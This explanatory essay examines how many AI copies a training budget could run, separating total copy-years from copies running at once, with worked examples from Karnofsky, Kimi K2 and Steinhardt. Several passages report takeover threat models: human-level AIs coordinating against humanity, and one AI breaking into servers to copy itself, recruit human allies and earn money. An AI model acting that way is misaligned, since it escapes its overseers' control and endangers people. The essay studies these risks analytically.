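# How many AI agents a training budget could run, and whether inference compute can be summed over time to count them

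## The claim that a training budget could run millions of copies

AI developers use computing power in two stages, training and inference. During training, thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Training takes vastly more computing than any single piece of inference, and the same chips can generally do both. A developer who has just trained a model therefore has enough computing power to run it many times over, and some writers on AI risk have tried to estimate how many.

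Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did the sum in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes is Karnofsky's blog). Karnofsky supposed that the first AI able to do more or less the same intellectual work as a person would take 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing one by the other gives a length of time:

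10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the exact quotient is nearer 317 million years, though the difference hardly matters with inputs this rough. Karnofsky's calculation is in a footnote, and in the main text he writes that the developer could use the same computing power to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". This wording restates about 300 million years of total running time as a number of copies, and gives the one-year duration only at the end.

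### What the units measure

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training budget is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a whole data center works, and the time needed to use a given training budget depends on this rate. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of that size every month. At that rate, the whole site could do the arithmetic for one GPT-4 training run in a little over a day.

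Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Liu's *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* uses a similar figure, 1.4 tokens per word. A copy is one running stream of work by a model, with its own context (the text it is working from). Many copies can share one stored set of weights, so starting another copy does not require training or storing another model. A copy-year is the work one copy does in a year at a stated speed. Twelve copies running for a month at that speed also make one copy-year.

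In these terms, Karnofsky's quotient is 300 million copy-years. He assumes the copies run at human speed, an assumption that comes from the source of his figures.

### Where the two inputs come from

Karnofsky adapted both numbers from a long draft report by Ajeya Cotra, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually known as "Bio Anchors". In an earlier Cold Takes post, he had called it the forecast he found most informative about transformative AI. Cotra wanted to estimate when a developer might be able to afford enough computing to train a "transformative model", not to count copies. But a large number of copies was part of her definition. According to a 2022 guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI, she defines a model as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

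Cotra based her estimate of the compute needed to run such a model on the human brain. Her central estimate for the brain was about 10^15 FLOP/s, and she put the model ten times higher, at about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much data as a person can in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The unit measures the compute used for a given amount of work, however fast the model does it. As Epoch AI explains, a model that uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads a thousand times as fast uses the same compute per subjective second as a person. So when Karnofsky allows 10^14 FLOP/s for one copy, he means a copy working at about human pace.

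He describes that 10^14 as about a tenth of the report's central estimate. It is a tenth of Cotra's figure for the brain but a hundredth of her figure for the model, which is 10^16. Using 10^16 with the same training budget lowers the result from 300 million copy-years to about 3 million.

Changing only one input is unfair to the method, however, because in Cotra's framework the two move together. For the hypotheses to which she gave most weight, she calculated the training budget like this:

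Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second. H is the "effective horizon", roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The bracketed term is the number of such stretches of experience that training requires, and it grows with P, the number of weights. Karnofsky's calculation divides the training budget by F, so F cancels, leaving the total length of the model's training experience in subjective seconds. On these assumptions, the training budget could run the model for as long as that experience would last at human speed. The result is enormous because Cotra expected neural networks to need far more experience than people do.

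The formula also supports Karnofsky's remark that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher figure than his. A model that takes more compute to run has more weights, and so needs more training data. In Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis centres on about 10^32 FLOP for training. Dividing by 10^16 FLOP per second gives 300 million copy-years, the same as Karnofsky's result. Her medium-horizon hypothesis centres on about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which gives nearly 100 billion copy-years.

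The headline number warrants caution because the training budget behind it is so uncertain. Cotra called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, with plausible values from one subjective second to several subjective years. Depending on the horizon, her median training budgets range from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. If running one copy takes 10^16 FLOP per second, those budgets would cover about 30 million to about 300 trillion copy-years.

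Karnofsky chose 10^30 FLOP from the low end because he was imagining human-level AI arriving fairly soon, around 2036. The figure is at about the 30th percentile of the short-horizon hypothesis and is about ten times the compute available that year in Cotra's central forecast. It is also far more than known models have used. In its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimates 3.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Karnofsky's budget is nearly 28,000 times that. But Epoch AI's forecast of chip supply allowed for training runs of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030, a range that includes Karnofsky's figure.

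Human-level AI might also need a much smaller training budget. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with foreseeing the growth in computing but finds that she badly underestimated progress in algorithms, which her model put at about 30% a year when it was actually about 200%. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with a smaller training budget, which buys fewer copy-years unless the cost of running the model falls by as much. So the error that made Cotra's dates too late may also make Karnofsky's population estimate too large, depending on how far the running cost drops.

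Karnofsky himself calls the report a bounding exercise, and says he reads it as a forecast of one model from one giant training run only to make the picture concrete. He says a developer might prefer fewer copies of a bigger model or more copies of a smaller one, and expects the total output to be at least as great.

### Why the number matters

Many accounts of how AI could overpower humanity depend on superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky cites, wrote of "cognitive superpowers" that would put a system so far beyond people at research, hacking, persuasion and strategy that resistance would be hopeless. Karnofsky does not reject that case, but he argues that even AIs with only roughly human abilities could win if there were enough of them and they acted together, by outnumbering people and commanding more resources. He asks the reader to imagine a huge and fast-growing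 population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the Internet.

The argument depends on the number of copies, since the AIs need not be superhuman in any other way, so Karnofsky compares that number with human institutions. Several hundred million is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. It is also 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. But each comparison is between a number of people and an amount of work. Once 300 million copy-years have been used, running any more copies requires more computing, whereas most of Google's employees will still be there the following year.

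Karnofsky expects somebody to run millions of copies. He calls the figure "just a starting point", because copies that can do human-level work can earn money to buy or rent more hardware. He thinks this could quickly bring the population to billions. The copies could also research how to use computing power more efficiently, so that the same machines could run more copies, which could join the research. If this is right, the size of the initial population matters less than whether it is large enough to start this growth.

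The low running cost also matters if nobody has launched a large population of AIs. Karnofsky considers a world in which people deliberately restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers. He describes this world with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and start earning money, and the allies could rent more servers. To outsiders, this might look like people running a trading business.

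None of this follows from the number of copies alone. Karnofsky assumes from the outset that the AIs coordinate against humanity, and leaves the question of why they would to other essays. Some readers challenged this assumption when he cross-posted the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. One suggested that even a small difference in goals might be enough to end cooperation among very powerful systems. Three hundred million copies that did not act together would resemble a workforce or a crowd more than an army.

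Another reader there asked a more practical question, whether the developer owns the computers. If it does, they are free to run copies once training ends. If it rents them, it might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies. Karnofsky replied, in the comments under the Forum's copy of the Cold Takes essay, that the basic idea is about having "2x the resources" that training takes. He conceded that the first such model might use up everything its developer had. But he argued that a developer able to raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked, and that as computing gets cheaper, somebody else would soon be able to afford both training and running the copies.

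That answer is reasonable, and it makes the claim more exact. With rented machines, the 300 million copy-years come out of a second budget as large as the first. With machines the developer owns, nobody needs to find the training budget again, but the number of copies running at any moment then depends on how fast those machines are. Karnofsky's division contains no figure for that. (They must also have enough memory to hold the model and its copies' work in progress.)

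### Other versions of the claim

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the benefits that "powerful AI" might bring, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the resources used to train such a model "can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it". He added that this matched the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. Each instance would absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed up the result as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He based the speeds on models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He did not show how he reached the number of instances, beyond the remark about clusters.

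Amodei's "millions" of copies would run faster than Karnofsky's "several hundred million", so the counts alone don't show how much work each group would do. Three million copies at a hundred times human speed would do 300 million human-speed copy-years of work in one year, which equals Karnofsky's total. One million at ten times human speed would do a thirtieth of that. The two estimates also share some origins, since Cotra writes that her report grew out of discussions with Amodei and another technical adviser, Paul Christiano, though she warns that it does not represent their views.

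In January 2026 Amodei repeated the passage almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about risks. Fortune (2026) reported the passage as a prediction that clusters would be able to run millions of superhumanly fast instances by about 2027. In the essay, Amodei also asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and to consider how a national security adviser should respond to it. He writes that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. The 50 million is a figure for a thought experiment, and he does not derive it from any amount of computing. His argument depends less on the headcount than Karnofsky's does, because his country also has superior ability and speed.

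Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this claim even less. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and its online supplement addresses the question *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* They reply that a new person takes decades to raise, while a company can immediately copy a trained, "adult" AI onto as many computers as it has. They expect little delay between when AIs become able to take over with a million instances and when a million instances are running. In a note, they estimate that around 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were probably running at any given time in August 2025, shortly after its release. But they put little weight on the comparison with a civilization, because they doubt that one AI instance will ever be much like one person.

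Their 200,000 and Amodei's millions are numbers of copies running at the same time. Karnofsky's 300 million is an amount of work, and it becomes a number of copies only because he chose to spread it over a year. Similarly, a firm with the money for 12,000 hours of work could employ six people full-time for a year or 300 people for a week. Dividing a training budget by the compute one copy uses in a year gives an amount of work, measured in copy-years. To convert that into a number of copies, we also have to specify how long they run.

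## From training budget to copy-years

Karnofsky estimated both of his inputs for an AI that nobody had built. For an existing language model, the calculation requires only the number of weights and the number of training tokens, and some developers publish both.

### Three tokens of running for each token of training

When a language model processes a token, the computer takes a list of numbers through the model's layers, multiplying them by the weights in each layer and adding up the products. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP per token. Researchers call this computation a forward pass, and it is all that inference requires.

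Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how a small change to each weight would have affected the error in the model's prediction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. For every layer, the computer has to find how the error depends on the layer's weights, which shows how to adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to move back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as much compute as the forward pass. The backward pass thus takes 4N operations per token, bringing the total for training to 6N. Adjusting the weights adds little, since developers make one adjustment for a large batch of tokens.

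Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave both figures as rules of thumb. (Amodei was one of the co-authors.) If D is the number of training tokens, then:

Training budget = 6 × N × D FLOP

Cost of running = 2 × N FLOP per token

Tokens the budget buys = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The number of weights cancels, much as the compute needed to run the model cancelled in Cotra's framework. A bigger model takes more compute to run, but its training budget was bigger in the same proportion. The result is three times the training data, counting a text twice if the developer trained on it twice.

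A developer who trains a model on more data can also run it for longer on the same budget. If two developers have equal budgets and one trains a model half the size on twice as much text, that developer's budget is enough to run the model for twice as many tokens. How fast the number of tokens grows with the budget therefore depends on how developers divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models, with the data growing only as the 0.27th power of the budget. On that advice, a developer with ten times the budget would use less than twice the data, and so could run the model for less than twice as many tokens. If the developer kept the model the same size and put the whole increase into data, the budget would be enough for ten times as many tokens.

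The cancellation also assumes that the developer runs the model it has just trained. If it runs a model one third the size, the compute used to train on one token can generate nine tokens of output.

### A worked example: Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a large language model, in July 2025. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a successor that uses about three times as many weights for each token, but the Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), has both numbers we need. K2 uses 32.6 billion weights for each token, and the team trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

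Training budget: 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Running cost: 2 × 32.6 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP per token

Tokens the budget buys: 3 × 15.5 trillion = 46.5 trillion

A copy running at 35 tokens per second produces about 1.1 billion tokens in a year. Dividing 46.5 trillion tokens by that figure gives about 42,000 copy-years.

That figure depends on the speed of each copy. At 70 tokens per second, the same budget yields only 21,000 copy-years, although the amount of text is the same. Even 35 tokens per second is about 26 words per second, several times faster than a person reads, so these copy-years are not equivalent to those in Karnofsky's estimate, which assume human pace.

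His total was about 7,500 times larger. His training budget of 10^30 FLOP is about 330,000 times K2's, but his figure for running one copy, 10^14 FLOP/s, is also about 44 times the 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s that a copy of K2 needs at 35 tokens per second. Dividing 330,000 by 44 gives the full 7,500-fold difference.

Small details of the training hardly change the result. For example, the team ended pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large stock of text, with two special phases totaling 460 billion tokens. If the 15.5 trillion doesn't already include those tokens, they would add about 3%.

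### When the total is a fair measure

The copies produce the same 46.5 trillion tokens whether 42,000 of them work for a year or ten work for 4,200 years. If a job splits into independent pieces and has no deadline, the choice makes no difference, and adding up compute over time is sound.

The total is useful for a job like searching a huge archive for a certain kind of error. Suppose a copy needs 2,000 tokens to read a page and comment on it. K2's training budget would then cover about 23 billion pages, whether the copies finished in a month or a century. But a developer facing an emergency next week needs to know how many pages the copies can check by then, and can't work that out from the total. The total also doesn't help much with a long proof in which every step depends on the one before.

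Reading also uses up the budget. A forward pass takes about the same compute whether the model is reading a token or writing one, so copies could write "three output tokens for each training token" only if they read almost nothing. A copy that reads nine tokens for every one it writes uses only a tenth of its budget for output. Copies that use software tools may read the same text more than once. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated processing of a growing context among the overheads of such work.

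### Models that use only some of their weights

K2 has 1.04 trillion weights in total, about 32 times the 32.6 billion used in the calculation. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which means that most of its weights sit in 384 blocks, called experts, and each token uses only eight of them plus one more that all tokens share. Only the active weights are used in the arithmetic for a token, so N has to be the active number in both the 6N rule and the 2N rule. Using the active number for training and the total for running would give about 1,300 copy-years instead of 42,000. The inactive weights still take up memory, which affects how many chips a copy needs but not the number of copy-years.

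This design can also reduce the training budget. In small-scale experiments, the Kimi Team found that a model with 48 times as many experts as it used for each token needed 1.69 times less compute to reach a given accuracy at predicting text than a model with eight times as many. Such a saving reduces the copy-years if it comes from training on fewer tokens, because the smaller budget could run the model for less time. If it comes from using fewer active weights for each token, training and running both take less compute and the number of tokens stays the same.

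### Long contexts

The 2N rule leaves out the part of attention's compute that grows with context length. Attention is the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues ignored this part because their contexts were only 1,024 tokens long. Ignoring it is also reasonable for K2's training, since nearly all of its pre-training used contexts of 4,096 tokens.

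The three-to-one ratio fails because developers do most of the training on short contexts and users then give the model long ones. Long contexts alone would not change the ratio. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, includes a derivation in which the backward pass through attention also takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. If a developer trained at the same context length at which the copies later worked, attention would therefore raise training and inference compute by the same factor. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that a single attempt at a task during training can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

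The K2 report allows a rough estimate of the difference. The team considered giving the model 128 attention heads, the units that do the comparing, instead of 64, and calculated that this would increase inference FLOP by 83% at a context of 128,000 tokens. The existing 64 heads must therefore already account for about 83% of the FLOP. The remaining 17% cannot exceed the 2N of the simple rule, so a token at that context length takes up to six times 2N FLOP. A copy that always worked with such a long context would exhaust the budget up to six times as fast. Most work starts with a short context that gradually fills up, so the average increase would be smaller.

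### Reinforcement learning

The calculation so far assumes that the model only reads text during training. Developers now follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. The model has to write every attempt before the developer can train on it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 2N FLOP per token for the writing and 6N for the training pass that follows, so inference accounts for a quarter of the 8N total in this stage.

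Each token of reinforcement learning then takes as much compute as running the model for four tokens, since 8N divided by 2N is four. If R is the number of tokens the model writes and trains on in this stage, the training budget could run the model for 3D + 4R tokens. For K2 we know D but not R, so the figure of 46.5 trillion tokens covers only pre-training and is too low for the whole of training.

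How much too low the figure is depends on how heavily a developer uses reinforcement learning, which varies a great deal. In *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly released family of models, pre-training still took most of the chip-hours. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best split of a fixed budget gives reinforcement learning about 20% for a model with 50 million weights and about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, but the share rose with size.

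Some coding models are well above those shares. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company used more compute after pre-training than in pre-training the base model. Its next model, Composer 2, started from Kimi K2.5, a later relative of K2. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as writing in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute in the finished model came from that base. The other three quarters included further pre-training on code, so the share for reinforcement learning was somewhat less than three quarters.

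If K2's pre-training were likewise only a quarter of some final model's training, the full training budget would be enough to run the model for 186 trillion tokens, or about 168,000 copy-years, four times as much as the pre-training budget alone. The total would be higher because the developer had used four times as much compute on training, which need not mean that the model is any better value.

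One reader of Karnofsky's post wondered whether a self-improving AI might have to keep learning while it works. The 8N figure gives a rough estimate of the compute this would take. If every copy of K2 trained on each token it wrote, K2's pre-training budget would cover 11.6 trillion tokens, or about 10,500 copy-years. Continual learning of this kind would cut the population to a quarter of its size.

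### From operations to chip-hours

A developer who has finished training does not hold a stock of FLOP. It has chips, or the money to rent them, and an hour on a chip can yield more or fewer useful operations in inference than in training. For the same number of chip-hours, the sum becomes:

Tokens = 3D × (peak speed in inference ÷ peak speed in training) × (utilization in inference ÷ utilization in training)

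Peak speed is the chip's maximum FLOP/s, and utilization is the share of that maximum that does useful work.

The first ratio is often above one. Chips can do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer digits, and a trained model usually tolerates rounding better than a model in training does. The Kimi Team avoided 8-bit arithmetic when training K2 because early tests suggested it might harm the model. Developers worry less about this for inference. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unrelated family of open models, was released in 8-bit and 4-bit versions as well as with the full weights. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a peak speed for the type of chip that trained K2 that is about 1.5 times higher with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. The gain disappears if the developer also trained in 8 bits, as MiniMax did with M2. It also disappears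 if a compressed model stores its weights in 4 bits but still does the arithmetic in 16, since that saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

The second ratio is usually below one and can be far below it. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training uses 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20%, because so much of reinforcement learning is inference. For the simulation in their appendix, they give an even lower range of 1 to 10%. During inference, a model generates each copy's text one token at a time, and the chips spend much of the time fetching weights from memory.

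Measurements from reinforcement learning also suggest that chips do arithmetic more slowly when writing than when training. Gholipour and colleagues report that in earlier studies, writing the attempts took roughly 70%, 85% or over 90% of the time for each training step. In their own tests it took 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. By the 8N count, writing is a quarter of the arithmetic, so if it takes 70% of the time on the same chips, it runs at about a seventh of the rate of the training pass.

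That comparison underestimates how efficient ordinary inference is. In many reinforcement learning systems, chips that finish early sit idle until the longest attempt is done, whereas a company serving customers can give them new work immediately. Still, I expect the same chip-hours to produce fewer tokens than the simple sum gives, unless lower precision makes up the difference.

Here is what each change would do to K2's total if everything else stayed the same:

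| Assumption | Tokens (trillions) | Copy-years at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum, 3D | 46.5 | 42,000 |
| Inference in 8-bit arithmetic, training in 16-bit | 71 | 64,000 |
| 25% utilization in training, 10% in inference | 19 | 17,000 |
| Context of 128,000 tokens throughout | 8 | 7,000 |

The effects multiply, so a long context and low utilization together would leave roughly 3,000 copy-years. For a particular use, the simple sum could be ten times too high or a few times too low.

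### If the developer rented the chips

Karnofsky's reply to the objection about rented computers was that somebody would soon be able to pay for both training and running the copies. Chip-hours can also be used to estimate what that would cost. For a model like K2, a second budget equal to the training budget would not be a large sum. At the utilization and prices that Denain and Wu assume ($1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour), K2's pre-training would cost about $4 million to $17 million. *Olmo 3* cites a published estimate of about $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which K2's design was based.

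The objection does describe real companies. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, rents all the computing power it uses for research and development, and its competitor Z.ai appears to rent most of it. But the final training runs that produce finished models take only part of a company's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate the share at about 10% for OpenAI, 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, over periods of about a year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A company that redirected a year's research spending to inference could therefore buy inference worth between four and ten times what its final training runs cost. It would have to stop most of its research, and the comparison is in dollars, so how well it holds for tokens depends on utilization.

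Another reader asked about a company that spends 99% of its budget on training. Such a company could still run a fair number of copies. If K2's pre-training were the 99%, the remaining 1% would be enough for about 470 billion tokens, or 425 copy-years.

Karnofsky conceded that his reply is weakest for the first model of its kind. I think he is right that the money would follow, but his reply also assumes that enough chips are available to rent.

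Renting and owning chips also differ in how compute can be spread over time, which affects the sum. A cloud provider that charges by the chip-hour will charge the same for a thousand chips for one hour as for one chip for a thousand hours, if it has the thousand chips. A renter can save money in a quiet month and use it to run more copies in a busy one. An owner can't save computing power this way, because leaving a chip idle one month doesn't increase its capacity the next.

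## From copy-years to copies running at once

A developer's chips can do a certain number of operations per second, which limits how many copies can run at any moment. The training run shows roughly what that rate is. A cluster that used 10^30 FLOP in one year must have averaged about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and a cluster that used the same budget in three months must have been four times as fast. Dividing the cluster's speed by the speed that one copy needs gives the number of copies:

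Copies at once = training budget ÷ (training duration × FLOP/s per copy)

Karnofsky's division gives a number of seconds. Dividing that by the length of the training run in seconds gives a number of copies. If the total is already in copy-years, dividing it by the length of the run in years gives the same result.

The result still needs correcting for lower precision, poor utilization and long contexts, which change it by the same factors as they change the total. The chips also might not have enough memory for so many copies.

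The formula works because a training cluster is already running the model on a huge amount of text. If the Kimi Team had trained K2 on its 15.5 trillion tokens in 100 days, the cluster would have processed about 1.8 million tokens per second. Running the model takes a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, so the same cluster could handle 5.4 million tokens per second, enough for about 154,000 copies at 35 tokens per second each.

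### The two examples with a duration added

For Karnofsky's hypothetical AI, at 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, the answer depends on the length of training like this:

| Length of training run | Average cluster speed (FLOP/s) | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 billion |
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10^22 | 320 million |
| 2 years | 1.6 × 10^22 | 160 million |

All three rows total about 320 million copy-years. Karnofsky's wording matches the middle row, so it correctly describes what the training cluster could run if training took a year. In an appendix to the Cold Takes essay, he imagines the company quickly starting to run "hundreds of millions or more" copies, meaning copies running at once. That claim holds up well, because with his inputs the number falls below 200 million only if training takes more than 19 months, and below 100 million only if it takes more than three years.

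For K2, with each copy running at 35 tokens per second and three assumed durations, the results are:

| Length of training run | Tokens per second, all copies | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17.9 million | 510,000 |
| 100 days | 5.4 million | 154,000 |
| 365 days | 1.5 million | 42,000 |

Shorter runs need more chips. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, the cost of K2's pre-training corresponds to between 2.5 million and 6 million chip-hours. Finishing in 30 days would take roughly 3,500 to 8,000 chips running day and night, while a year-long run would take roughly 300 to 700. Both runs train the same model with the same number of operations, but the developer that finishes in 30 days can run twelve times as many copies because it has twelve times as many chips.

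The budget and the duration have to cover the same work. If the budget includes only pre-training, the duration should too, because adding the weeks a developer later spends on reinforcement learning would make the cluster look slower than it was. Time lost to breakdowns has the same effect. The formula gives an average speed, so if the developer added chips during the run, the cluster available at the end can run more copies than the formula shows.

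### Why the total cannot replace the rate

Suppose two developers have each trained Karnofsky's AI, one in three months and the other in two years, and both face a week-long emergency. In that week, the first developer's cluster can do about 24 million copy-years of work and the second's about 3 million. The second developer can't make up the difference with chip time it left unused last month or chip time it will have next year. It could borrow against next year's income to rent more machines, but only if their owners were willing to rent them out.

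With no emergency, the two developers could do the same amount of work only if each stopped after using as much compute to run copies as it had used in training. The first would reach that point after three months and the second after two years, but an owner has no reason to stop there. If both ran copies for two years, the first would get about 2.5 billion copy-years, eight times as many as the second. An owner can use the training budget to work out how long it takes to match the compute used in training, but the budget does not limit how much work the copies can do.

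The developer might also need the cluster for other work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions a common assumption in arguments for explosive growth, that a company will train a digital AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of instances on the same machines. A company that wants an even better model will need some of those machines for the next training run, which leaves fewer for running copies. The formula therefore gives the maximum number of copies the cluster could run if the developer used it for nothing else.

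For a large company, though, the training cluster may be only a small part of the fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. It also estimates that a company with 1 million could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. If such a company had just finished one of those runs and used all its chips for inference, it could run dozens of times as many copies as the formula gives.

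### How long training runs last

Training runs were once very short. The Swiss research institute IDSIA trained one image-recognition network in about four hours in 2011, according to Epoch AI's table of notable models. Runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.2 a year since 2010. Runs for the largest language models have lengthened faster, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis of 38 models.

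Because training runs are getting longer, growth in a training budget's copy-years overstates growth in the number of copies the training cluster can run at once. If runs take 1.4 times as long each year, then after five years the growth factor for copy-years will be more than five times the growth factor for copies running at once.

Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can't change its chips or methods once training has begun. If each year of waiting multiplies what a given amount of money can achieve by g, a run of L years achieves an amount proportional to:

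L × g^(−L)

A longer run gains from the first factor and loses from the second. The best length is 1 ÷ ln(g) years. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware at a given price improves 1.35-fold, so g is about 4. The best length is then about 8.6 months, which is also Epoch's central estimate. Its 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and it expects frontier runs to reach the limit around 2027.

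Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year, and its central estimate is that frontier runs will reach that length around March 2029. To find how much computing each model's hardware could have done in a full year, the researchers divided its training compute by the length of its run, which is also the first step in the formula for copies. They had both figures for only 19 of the 42 frontier models they studied. They add that runs may stop getting longer well before they reach a year, because developers compete to release products and one scenario in their earlier work set the limit at six months. If progress in chips and algorithms slowed, developers would gain less by waiting to start a run, and runs could last longer than a year.

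GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, well below all these limits. Karnofsky's cluster could run 630 million copies at once if training took six months, about 440 million if it took 8.6 months, and 320 million if it took a year. So his number for a one-year run is, if anything, a little low for a cluster that could train such a model on a normal schedule.

### The 1.8-million-year forecast

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt forecast the properties of a large language model in 2030, which he called GPT2030. He estimated that the compute used to train it would be enough for it to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. His forecast shows how easily a total amount of work can be treated as a number of copies running at once, because he converts the same 1.8 million years in two ways that do not agree.

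Steinhardt started from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and which needs 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP for a forward pass on one token. The training compute would therefore be enough to process about 9 × 10^11 tokens. At 500 tokens per minute, his estimate of human thinking speed, that is about 3,400 years of thinking.

For 2030, Steinhardt assumed a training budget of 10^28 FLOP, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. He then used the Chinchilla scaling law, a later rule than Kaplan's, under which the best model size and the amount of training data both grow as the square root of the budget. The number of copy-years grows at the same rate, so it rises by a factor of about 180. GPT-3 was also four times too large for its budget by this rule, so he multiplied by another four and got about 2.5 million copy-years.

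He lowered this because developers might run out of good text. If high-quality text were a strict limit, the increase due to growth in the budget might be only 8-fold. Developers who wrote extra training data with their own models might get a 300-fold increase, since making the data takes compute as well. He settled on a 100-fold increase, and on 1.8 million years. (Multiplying 3,400 by 4 and by 100 gives nearer 1.4 million, but the difference is small beside the width of his range.)

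The figure of 1.8 million years is a carefully calculated total. He then assumed that each copy would work at five times human speed, and wrote that 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. Elsewhere in the forecast, he estimated how many copies could learn in parallel. He divided the 1.8 million years by a training run of at most 1.2 years, a limit from earlier work on how long runs should last, and concluded that the developer would have enough chips to run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

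The second calculation uses the formula correctly. On that cluster, 1.8 million years of work takes 1.2 years to finish. Making each copy five times as fast doesn't shorten that time, because each copy then needs five times as many operations per second, so the cluster can run only 300,000 copies at once.

Finishing in 2.4 months requires a cluster six times as large as the one from a 1.2-year training run, because 1.8 million copies at five times human speed do as much work as 9 million at human speed. A factor of 1.2 comes from treating 1.8 million years as 1.8 million copies, which would be right for a one-year run. The remaining factor of five comes from the speed-up. The two cluster sizes match only if training itself took 2.4 months.

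That isn't an absurd length for a training run, since GPT-4's took only a few weeks longer. Steinhardt's 1.2 years was also the maximum length of a run, which makes his 1.5 million copies a minimum. With a run of 8.6 months, the formula gives 2.5 million human-speed copies, and the 2.4-month figure is too short by a factor of about 3.6. Steinhardt also thought a developer with strong reasons might run copies on ten times as much hardware as it used for training. With six times as much, it could finish the work in 2.4 months even after a 1.2-year run. But it would have to find the extra chips, and how many it could find doesn't depend on the training budget.

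Rose Hadshar's *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* compares these quantities with human institutions to help readers grasp them. Hadshar noticed that Steinhardt seemed to use different numbers of copies for different figures. For the 2.4 months, a footnote suggests that he was "taking a central estimate of 1.8 million copies". For his claim that copies could do 2,500 years of learning in a day, a second footnote suggests that he used a lower limit of 1 million copies and left out the speed-up.

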